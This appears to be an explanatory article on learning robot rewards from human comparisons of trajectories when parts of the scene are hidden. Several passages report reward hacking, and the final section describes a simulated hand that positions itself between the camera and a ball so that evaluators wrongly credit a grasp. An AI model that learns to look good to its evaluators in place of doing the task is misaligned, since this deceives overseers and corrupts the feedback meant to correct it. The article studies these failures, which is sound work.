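# Learning Robot Reward Functions from Trajectory Comparisons under Partial Observability

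## Background: comparisons, rewards and hidden state

Reward learning from trajectory comparisons is a way to teach a robot what people want it to do. A person, called the evaluator, watches recordings of two attempts by the robot at a task and says which was better. After a few hundred of these answers, a program fits a reward function to them, which scores the robot's behaviour moment by moment. The robot then practises until its behaviour scores well. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

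Much of the theory behind learning rewards from trajectory comparisons assumes that the evaluator can see everything that matters. In a real kitchen or warehouse, a gripper can block the camera, a drawer can be shut, or a motor can strain with no outward sign. This is called partial observability, which means that what the evaluator sees does not determine the true state of the world.

### Why engineers learn rewards

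For simple tasks an engineer can write the scoring rule directly, but an optimiser exploits whatever the rule leaves out. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* (2019) describes a racing car in a computer game that was given speed as its only goal. It accelerated fully and spun in a tight circle. Erdem Bıyık, then a graduate student at Stanford, had the same problem with a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a cylinder and hold it in the air. As he recalls in I-Connect007's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want*, the written goal had three conditions: the hand is closed, the object is above a certain height, and the hand is at that height too. The arm rolled the cylinder to the edge of the table, knocked it upward and made a fist next to it in mid-air.

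Household tasks are harder still. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, take cleaning a table or scrambling an egg as their examples. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and there is no obvious formula that turns sensor readings into "clean". Even a written reward that gets the job done can omit things people care about. In a navigation experiment in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the written reward could produce paths that ran close to obstacles, while people comparing pairs of paths preferred shorter, smoother ones with safer clearance. Adding a reward learned from those comparisons shortened the average path and raised the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision. (The written reward stayed in place; the learned one supplemented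 it.)

Robots can also learn rewards from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task, and an algorithm infers a reward that would explain their actions, a procedure called inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes near-optimal demonstrations, but Bıyık (2022) argues in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that people rarely provide them because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints, and human attention is limited. People also don't always want robots to act as they do. Stanford News reports earlier findings that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they do themselves. Comparing two finished attempts is much easier for a person than demonstrating the task, but it provides much less information, at most one bit per answer.

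One could instead ask people to score each trajectory out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons and scores can also convey different information. In *RoboArena* (2025), a distributed scheme for testing general-purpose robot policies in the real world, evaluators gave each attempt a partial-success score and separately said which of two policies they preferred. The preference did not match the scores in 11% of the paired tests. In some of these, the scores tied but the evaluator clearly preferred one policy, for instance one that moved decisively over one that succeeded by chance after several tries.

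### States, trajectories and returns

Take a robot arm that moves drinking glasses from a rack to a shelf. The *state* $s$ is the complete situation at one moment: the angle and speed of every joint, the position of every glass, whether one of them has a crack. An *action* $a$ is the command the motors receive for one time step. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, and a *segment* is a short piece cut from it. The *return* is the sum of rewards along the trajectory,

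$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum.

A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses actions from what it has sensed. When the sensors capture the whole state, the policy is a function from states to probabilities over actions. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. States, actions and rewards, together with the probability of each next state given the current state and action, make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

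Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the reward is −0.1 for each time step, 5 for placing a glass on the shelf and −2 for knocking another glass, with no discounting. Trajectory A places the glass in 20 careful steps, for a return of 5 − 2 = 3. Trajectory B places it in 10 quick steps but knocks another glass on the way, for a return of 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, so A is better by 1.

### From returns to answers and back

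People are not perfectly consistent judges, so the method needs a rule for how often an evaluator picks the better trajectory. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(G(A)-G(B))\big)}.$$

The left side is the probability that the evaluator prefers A to B. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the evaluator's choices depend on the difference in return. At $\beta = 1$, a return difference of 1 gives 0.73, so the evaluator should choose the careful arm in about 73 of 100 showings. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal returns give 0.50. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a probability of winning. Only the product of $\beta$ and the return difference enters the formula, so the evaluator's choices can't distinguish a large $\beta$ with small differences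 from a small $\beta$ with large ones.

Under this formula, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward between two trajectories grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which caps the probability of choosing the better trajectory at 0.95.

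In practice the reward function is unknown and the answers are known, so the fitting runs in the opposite direction. The program starts with a guess $\hat r$, usually a neural network, adds up its predicted rewards along each trajectory, and puts the totals into the formula to get a predicted probability $\hat P$. It then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B)} \log \hat P(A \succ B),$$

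where A is the trajectory the evaluator preferred in each pair. If the network gives the preferred trajectory a probability of 0.88, that answer adds 0.13 to the loss. If the evaluator picks the other one, the answer adds 2.13. The size of the correction follows the surprise: at $\beta = 1$, an expected answer pushes the two predicted returns apart with a force of 0.12, and the contrary answer pushes them the other way with a force of 0.88. No one ever tells the network which moment of a trajectory earned the preference. It has to work that out from many pairs that share some moments and differ in others.

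The usual training loop has three parts, which Christiano and colleagues ran at the same time. The policy produces trajectories, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the predicted reward. The program picks pairs of segments from those trajectories and asks a person to compare them. The reward network trains on all the answers so far, and its new predictions become the rewards used to train the policy. All three parts need to keep running throughout training. When the researchers gathered all comparisons at the start, the policy drifted into behaviour that those comparisons did not cover. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

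The results were good enough that later work followed the same approach. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do repeated backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons given in under an hour. The human-feedback results warrant some caution because each curve on the robotics tasks comes from a single run and the researchers themselves judged the backflips.

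### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues trace this line of work back to about 2011, when Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published *Preference-based policy learning*. Over the next few years, Akrour and co-workers built systems in which people gave feedback on whole trajectories. These systems handled small discrete problems or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and relied on the reward being linear in hand-coded features.

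*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) brought the approach to robotics, using continuous trajectories of a car among other moving agents. The program generated each pair of trajectories for comparison, choosing pairs that obeyed the car's dynamics and ruled out as much as possible of the remaining space of candidate rewards. It reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their comparisons. The researchers then tested it with real people.

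In the same year, Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-coded features with deep networks and trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's systems but less than ten times as much human time, because their evaluators watched clips of only one to two seconds.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce human effort. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes two examples: PEBBLE, an algorithm that re-scores stored experience whenever the reward model changes, and B-Pref, a benchmark that replaces people with simulated teachers whose errors the experimenter controls. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) train a policy on segment comparisons without a reward model. They describe Bradley–Terry over summed rewards as the field's general assumption, but share a growing doubt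 about using it for segments, since people also seem to judge where a segment leaves the robot.

### What full observation buys

If the evaluator sees the entire state and answers any number of questions, the choice probabilities determine the return of every possible trajectory up to one additive constant. This result comes from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates it in terms of returns, as here.

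The argument is short. Ask about the same pair often enough and the share of answers converges on the true probability $P$. The Bradley–Terry formula is invertible, so

$$G(A) - G(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A share of 0.73 corresponds to a return difference of 1. Comparing every trajectory with one fixed reference determines all returns up to an additive constant, the unknown return of the reference. This constant shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. An unknown $\beta$ doesn't either, since it only scales all the differences by a common factor.

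Comparisons still don't determine the reward function itself, which matters to anyone who wants to read or reuse it. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state that equals $k$ at all starting states and zero at terminal states. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ changes the return of every complete trajectory by $-k$, because the other terms cancel in sequence. For the glass-carrying arm, such a $\Phi$ could add reward for every centimetre towards the shelf and subtract the same amount for every centimetre back, and no comparison of complete trajectories would reveal it. Rewards for moves that can never occur in the training environment can also take any value, so the old answers give no information about those moves if the arm later goes to a room where they do occur.

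An evaluator who errs in the Bradley–Terry way reveals more than one who never errs, because unfailing answers give only a ranking. For example, suppose that breaking a glass has return 0, leaving it in the rack has return 1 and placing it on a high shelf has return 10. Changing the 1 to a 9 preserves the ranking but can change what a robot arm should do. If the arm has an even chance of breaking the glass on the way up, trying has an expected return of 5, so it should try when leaving the glass is worth 1 but not when leaving it is worth 9. Skalse and colleagues say explicitly that recovering these magnitudes depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Neither condition holds for real people, so the theorem is best read as an upper limit on what comparisons can reveal. The theorem also requires the evaluator to see the state.

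### Hidden state and belief

The standard model of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards from before and adds a set of *observations* $o$, with a probability $P(o \mid s)$ of receiving each one in each state. A camera image, for example, is an observation that may be noisy, and many states may produce the same image.

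What replaces the state is a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states one might be in, given everything seen and done so far:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\; a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief $b_t(s)$, the probability that the hidden state is $s$ at time $t$, after every action and observation. The expected reward of an action $a$ is the average of $r(s,a)$ over this belief, $\sum_s b_t(s)\, r(s,a)$.

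The current image can leave out information that the reward depends on. For example, if a robot arm puts a glass in one of two identical cupboards and both doors are closed, the camera image is the same whichever cupboard holds the glass. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) calls this state aliasing. If opening the cupboard with the glass earns 1, and the belief that the glass is on the left is 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after the other, then opening the left door has an expected reward of 0.9 or 0.1. A reward model that takes only the current image has to assign the same value in both cases. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest making the reward depend on the whole sequence of observations and representing it with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. *Efficient Preference-Based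 Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) does this for camera images. Such a reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history and not only on the current state and action.

Evaluators also have beliefs, and these are about entire trajectories. Lang and colleagues write $B(\tau \mid o)$ for the probability the evaluator gives to trajectory $\tau$ after watching the recording $o$. They replace the true return in the Bradley–Terry formula with the expected return $\sum_\tau B(\tau \mid o)\,G(\tau)$. In the glass-carrying example, suppose the arm blocks the evaluator's view of the neighbouring glass in both attempts. If the evaluator is sure the slow attempt touched nothing but gives even odds that the quick one did, the expected return is 3 for the slow attempt and also 3, the average of 2 and 4, for the quick one. The preference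 for the quick attempt, A, drops from 0.73 to 0.50.

### Who cannot see what

"Partial observability" covers situations that call for quite different remedies, depending on who is missing the information.

Sometimes the evaluator sees less than the robot. For example, a simulated robot's controller sets the joint torques at every step, but a video clip does not show them. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from the benchmark tasks they used because a human supervisor could not see the torques. That was reasonable in simulation, where motors don't wear out. On a real arm, large torques would still wear out the motors, but the evaluator's answers would not reflect this. Lang and colleagues analyse this case, in which the policy has access to the full state but the feedback is based only on observations. They show that training can then favour behaviour that merely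 looks good.

In the reverse case, the robot sees less than the evaluator. A delivery robot might have one forward-facing camera and carry a tray of cups on its back. A person in the corridor sees a cup tip over and marks the run down, but nothing in the robot's own record distinguishes that run from a clean one. The reward model usually works from the same sensor record, so it cannot tell the runs apart either. It predicts equal returns for identical records, so the predicted preference is 0.50 and each comparison adds 0.69 to the loss, however many people answer. Zolnouri and Cayci study a related but milder problem. Their learner computes beliefs from noisy observations with an imperfect model of the world, while the preference labels follow the beliefs that a perfect model would give.

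Sometimes neither the robot nor the evaluator can see the fact that matters. For example, a warehouse arm stacks sealed cartons, one of which holds glassware, and no label says so. The evaluator prefers the faster of two stacking runs, which is reasonable because most cartons hold sturdier things. Such comparisons can teach the robot how people trade speed against care when a carton's contents are unknown, but not that this carton was fragile. A better camera on the robot or a better video for the evaluator wouldn't help while the carton stays shut. A longer recording can help. The two runs differ only in speed if the recording ends at the stack, but the evaluator can also take the broken glass into account if it continues until someone opens the carton.

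## Choosing what to compare: whole trajectories, segments or single moments

Before collecting comparisons, a designer has to decide whether evaluators will compare whole trajectories, segments or single moments. Assmus and colleagues note that feedback can cover any of these, as well as individual actions. Segments are more common than whole trajectories, largely because they save time. The evaluators that Christiano and colleagues hired averaged three to five seconds per answer, far less than Akrour's whole-trajectory systems needed.

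Christiano and colleagues chose a segment length by trial. With very short clips, evaluators spent most of their time working out what was happening, while with longer ones the time per answer grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers used the shortest clips in that proportional range. Longer clips improved the reward model more per answer but less per frame watched. Single frames did poorly, and on the simulated robots they would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

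Those tasks kept nearly everything relevant in view. When part of the situation is hidden, the case for longer recordings gets stronger.

### What a longer recording adds

Suppose a gripper closes on a glass behind a cereal box. At that moment nobody can tell whether the grip is good, but two seconds later the glass is either in the air or on its side. An evaluator who watches the whole attempt can use the later frames to judge the earlier ones.

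*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers a rough measure of how much later frames add, although its recordings show software in use, not robots. A reward model given only the first frame matched the recorded preferences 64.4% of the time. This rose to 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26, which cover about five seconds, so most of the gain came by the fourth frame. A longer recording is worth the evaluator's time only if something informative happens late in it, such as someone opening a drawer a minute after the robot shut it.

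Comparing whole trajectories also spares evaluators from judging moments that no one could score. While an arm is inside a cupboard, the video may show only its elbow. Christiano and colleagues let evaluators mark a pair of clips as impossible to compare, and discarded those pairs. That is sensible, but if the segments are short, the hidden stretches yield no usable comparisons, and the network has to extrapolate their reward from the visible ones. A comparison of complete attempts covers the time in the cupboard, because what happened there contributed to the result. But it constrains only the total reward, so the program still has to divide the credit among the steps.

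Some goals can't be judged from a short piece of the recording. "Put the glass back where you found it" depends on where the glass stood at the start, and "wipe each plate once" depends on which plates the robot has already wiped. A person who watches the whole attempt can judge both, but a reward model needs memory to do the same. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) provides this memory by scoring the recording up to each moment and adding up the scores.

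### Demonstrations that use knowledge the robot lacks

A person who demonstrates a task may act on something the robot can't see. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) tested how much this harms a policy trained on the demonstrations. The team placed a block outside the initial view of a two-armed robot, which had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it down elsewhere. Operators recorded demonstrations under three conditions. The team fine-tuned π0.5, an existing robot policy, on each set and then ran 30 trials per condition.

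| What the operator knew and did | Correct arm | Successful pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it at once | 50% | 33% |
| Had the robot's view but knew where the block was, and reached at once | 53% | 40% |
| Had the robot's view, leaned the robot over to look, then chose an arm | 100% | 60% |

With two arms, guessing gives 50%. The operators who reached at once had chosen the correct arm, but the robot's images contained no evidence for that choice, so the policy couldn't learn how to make it. Restricting the operator to the robot's view didn't help while the operator still knew which arm was correct. Including the act of looking in the demonstration did help. The 47-point gain in arm choice over the middle condition has a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 64 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The grasp itself seems no better. If only attempts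 with the correct arm could succeed, the three policies completed 10 of 15, 12 of 16 and 18 of 30 such attempts.

The study did not train a policy from comparisons, so applying its lesson to comparisons is an inference. When a robot learns from comparisons, its policy generates the attempts and can depend only on what the robot has sensed, so the attempts can't include actions based on information the robot lacked. If the robot leans over to look in some attempts and guesses in others, an evaluator who watches to the end will tend to prefer the attempts where it looks, because they more often end well. An evaluator who sees only a two-second segment may think the lean is a waste of time.

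The robot still has to try leaning before an evaluator can prefer it. When evaluators compare trajectories, the actions are based only on what the robot observed, but the evaluators' preferences can still depend on things it didn't observe, such as a cup tipping over behind its only camera.

### What people judge when a segment stops

A segment usually stops before the task is over. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two segments of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. One stops just before the car crashes. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second segment contains a penalty, which is small, so adding up the rewards favours the car that is about to hit the wall. Most people would presumably choose the other.

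That sum of rewards within the segment is the *partial return*,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t),$$

and the standard method puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula. It leaves out where the segment starts and where it ends.

Knox and colleagues propose *regret* instead, which measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ if the robot acts optimally from then on, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then acts optimally. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the *advantage* of the action. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Regret adds up the shortfalls:

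$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

If each action has only one possible outcome, the values of the intermediate states cancel and a segment's regret becomes $V^*(s_0) - \big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T)\big)$. The evaluator tends to prefer the segment with lower regret.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add one term to the sum of rewards and call the result the *bootstrapped return*:

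$$V(s_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $V(s_T)$ is the future return that the evaluator expects from the last state. This estimate may be wrong, and the evaluator may base it on suboptimal behaviour.

The glass-carrying arm shows how the three differ. Each step costs 0.1 and placing the glass earns 5, so an arm that is 20 steps from finishing has an optimal value of 5 − 2 = 3. Here are three ten-step segments in which the arm places nothing and knocks nothing over, assuming that the evaluator's expectations are correct:

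| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from 20 steps away to 10 steps away | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Moves from 20 steps away to 30 steps away | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hovers 10 steps away | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Partial return scores all three segments equally. Under regret, at $\beta = 1$, the evaluator prefers moving towards the shelf to moving away with probability 0.88, and to hovering with probability 0.73. Bootstrapped return also ranks moving towards the shelf above moving away, but it scores hovering as highly as moving towards the shelf because both segments leave the arm equally close to it.

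Much of this disagreement disappears with complete trajectories. Knox and colleagues show that regret and partial return predict the same answers if both trajectories start in the same state, both run to the end of the task and the outcome of every action is certain. The starting values are then equal and no reward remains to be earned, so these terms drop out. Bootstrapped return also reduces to partial return if the evaluator expects no further reward. This may be the best argument for comparing whole trajectories, because the designer doesn't need to know which account of human judgement is right.

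*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this argument. Its simulated evaluators compare complete trajectories by total reward because calculating regret would have taken too much computation in its larger tasks.

The evaluator also has to accept that the attempt is over. If the recording ends with a drawer closing on a leaning stack of plates, most people will think about what happens when somebody opens the drawer.

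### What the answers can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if the evaluator compares segments by regret, unlimited answers about every pair of segments of a given length would determine which policies are optimal. Regret is never negative, and it equals zero only when every action in the segment was optimal. The top-ranked segments therefore identify the best actions in every state, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake.

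Partial return has no such guarantee, and Knox and colleagues give three cases where it fails. In one, the evaluator never errs, so the answers, as before, give only a ranking. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of earning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet partial return gives the same ranking in both cases. An evaluator who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in the segment where it loses, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9.

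Comparing equally long segments can also fail when attempts can finish early. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both segments' partial returns by the same amount, so the evaluator's answers don't change, but the best policy can. If the reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches a goal, the robot should get there quickly. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, and the robot should then never arrive. Occasional mistakes by the evaluator don't help tell these rewards apart, because the probability of each answer is also the same.

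Comparing complete trajectories of different lengths can show which of two reward functions is right when they differ by a constant at every step. In the earlier example, the careful arm took 20 steps and the quick one 10, with returns of 3 and 2. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step makes the returns 5 and 3, and the predicted probability of preferring the careful arm rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

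Christiano and colleagues avoided the issue by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks. They said they did this because the end of an episode reveals information about the goal, but Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers commonly fix episode length partly because of this weakness as well.

In the third case, each segment is a single step. The discount factor doesn't affect the partial return of one step, so we can't infer from the person's answers how much they care about later rewards.

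### What people did in practice

To see which account fits real answers, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game. A van crosses a 10-by-10 grid, earning 50 for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks add or subtract small amounts. After playing, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

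The average loss per answer was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to assigning a typical answer a probability of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers very well. More direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a segment comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people tended to choose the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it started.

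The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always did. But the partial return model did worse than a random policy without a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve its performance. These results come from one small, fully visible game whose rewards the players had been taught, so we can't infer much from them about how large the gap would be in a kitchen.

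### When an advantage passes for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that programs built on partial return work so well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that a partial-return program recovered good reward functions even from the answers of people trained to judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step and put the totals into the same formula. When the answers follow regret, the number that fits them is the advantage, which the program treats as a reward.

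If the program learns the advantage exactly, this does no harm. The best action in every state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward, so a policy that maximises the total still picks the best actions. Training also gets easier, because each reward shows immediately whether the action was good. For the glass-carrying arm, a step towards the shelf has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −0.2.

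Even small errors in the estimates can lead the robot to behave badly. Suppose every estimate is too high by 0.15, an error that can't be detected by comparing equally long segments. A step towards the shelf then earns 0.15 and a step away loses 0.05. Moving back and forth earns 0.10 per round trip, so with no time limit or discounting the arm earns the most reward by never putting the glass down. If all such loops lose reward, the robot is instead biased towards ending the task, even when it should continue.

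The researchers compared this mistaken use of the advantage with a policy that picks the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Extending segments past the end of the task with steps that earn nothing partly fixes the problem, because it pulls the highest estimate in each state towards zero. The estimate doesn't reach zero, so a designer still has to check whether the robot is too strongly biased towards finishing the task or against it.

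### One goal, two beliefs about walls

An advantage also depends on what the evaluator believes the robot's actions will do. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with two simulated people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. One believes the walls are solid, while the other believes the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side.

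Suppose the robot starts one square up and one square right of the bottom left corner. In one segment it makes two moves into that corner, and in the other it makes two moves to the centre. Neither segment reaches the goal, so both have a partial return of zero. The person who believes the walls are solid counts eight more moves to the goal from the corner and four from the centre, and tends to prefer the centre. The person who believes the walls are passable counts two from the corner, one through the left wall and one through the bottom, and tends to prefer the corner.

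Now suppose the walls are solid and the robot has an accurate model of them. If its program interprets the second person's answers as advantages and assumes this person also knows the walls are solid, it can explain the preference only by assigning reward to the bottom left corner itself, and the robot would then pursue a goal the person never had.

A program that fits bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to an end value instead of a reward. It learns a reward function and an end-value function together. A reward counts whenever the robot visits a square, while an end value counts only if the segment stops there. If the second person favours segments that end in the corner but not those that pass through it, the program learns a high end value and no reward for the corner. It then keeps the reward function and discards the end values, along with the mistaken belief about walls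 that they reflect.

In simulation, the program recovered the same reward from both people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for only 25 squares. Learning slowed further when the researchers multiplied the end values by 2, 4 or 8. It sped up when every segment ended in the same state, because the end values then cancelled. They also cancel for complete trajectories that end in the same state.

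Marklund and Van Roy also prove a general version, which covers anyone who prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. If a reward function and an end-value function together reproduce all of that person's preferences between segments, the reward function ranks futures as the person would, even if the imagined futures are impossible. The theorem assumes that the person saw the segment itself correctly. Marklund and Van Roy leave open the separate problem of beliefs about what happened off camera.

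### Beliefs about what the robot can do

Evaluators also have opinions about how competent the robot is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but if the evaluator prefers it and the trained car drives poorly, the car falls off the cliff.

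Their model keeps the regret formula but replaces the optimal policy with the policy that the evaluator imagines the robot following. They argue that evaluators should ideally have in mind the best policy that training can produce. In a simplified setting with error-free answers about single steps, they show that misjudging the value of one action by $\delta$ lowers the trained policy's expected return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 1, the expected return can fall by up to 10.

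They then varied both the robot's clumsiness and the evaluator's belief about it on a simulated 7-by-7 grid with cliffs. For a robot that never slipped, the average return was 7.92 when the evaluator assumed perfect control and between 1.71 and 3.49 when the evaluator assumed some slipping. For the clumsiest robot, it was −7.36 when the evaluator's belief was correct and −8.45 when the evaluator assumed perfect control. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of clumsiness, but a slightly clumsy robot did better when the evaluator assumed perfect control. In this experiment, underrating a capable robot reduced the average return much more than overrating a clumsy one.

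The researchers also tested real people, in three groups of 46, using videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues advise telling evaluators about the robot's known limits and regularly showing them typical attempts by the current policy, including failures.

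Complete trajectories remove part of this problem, because the evaluator no longer has to guess how the car will drive after the segment ends. But the evaluator may still wonder whether the trained car could drive the cliff road again without slipping.

### What whole trajectories cost

A comparison of whole trajectories gives very little information about any one step. When the evaluator prefers one trajectory, fitting raises the predicted reward of every step in it equally (ignoring discounting), including steps that had nothing to do with the preference. One task in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* is to control a simulated patient's insulin over 5,760 steps, and each comparison gives at most one bit of information about all of them together. The paper suggests that this difficulty caused the noise in its results.

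Comparing segments reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that most methods fit their scores to whole segments or trajectories, then train the policy on single-step scores, which the comparisons never tested directly. Their method trains the policy on segment scores instead, and outperformed existing methods on simulated manipulation and walking tasks.

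Evaluators can also explain their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people record the reasons for each choice, and the reward model learns to predict those reasons as well. Reasons also help with long recordings, where one attempt may be faster and the other gentler. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* has people name the qualities they are comparing and judge each one separately, because an overall preference often depends on which quality they have in mind.

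A correction expresses a preference about a particular moment. When a person takes over from the robot, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats the corrected path as better than the one the robot had planned and compares the two step by step. *OHP-RL* (2026) also takes its preferences from the moments when people intervene. This works well for faults that are visible as they happen, but a person who intervenes live has not seen the later frames, so these methods lose the main benefit of a long recording.

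Luck is harder to deal with. An arm may swing carelessly past a row of glasses and happen to miss them all. An evaluator who judges by outcome will reward that attempt, which isn't necessarily a mistake. If other recordings show glasses falling and the reward model learns to penalise the fall, policy training will average over lucky and unlucky swings, and careless swinging will earn less reward on average than careful movement. This fails when the falls are rare or out of view, because the model may then learn to reward the speed of the swing. Evaluators can judge decisions instead, as some did in the RoboArena tests, but they need to know what the alternatives were, and some may still judge by outcome.

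And some facts, like the contents of a carton that nobody opens, never appear in any frame, however long the recording is.

### Which comparison suits which task

Short segments are the sensible choice for walking, balancing and other continuous movements in plain view. Evaluators can judge quality within a second or two, the movement may have no natural end, and shorter clips allow more comparisons in the same time. Fitting a model that allows for end values is safest, since partial return is the special case in which they are all zero.

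Whole trajectories suit tasks that take at most a few minutes and in which something stays hidden until late, such as packing a box, loading a cupboard or searching for an object. The recording should run until the hidden result comes into view, even if the robot has stopped moving by then. The two attempts being compared should start from the same situation and, where possible, end in the same one.

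Tasks that run for hours are too long to compare whole. The designer can cut them at points where the observations leave little doubt about the state, for example when the gripper is empty, the drawer is open and the arm is back at rest. Comparisons of single moments are best for faults a person can recognise on sight, such as a collision or a crushing grip, and they work better alongside longer comparisons than in place of them.

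## What goes wrong when evaluators cannot see the whole scene

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to compare short video clips. The hand moved between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

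A flat image leaves out depth, so a robot hand in front of a ball looks much the same as a hand grasping it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes how evaluators sometimes believed that the hand was grasping the ball and so gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour, which training then reinforced. Nobody designed this behaviour, and the robot didn't need to know that anyone was watching to learn it.

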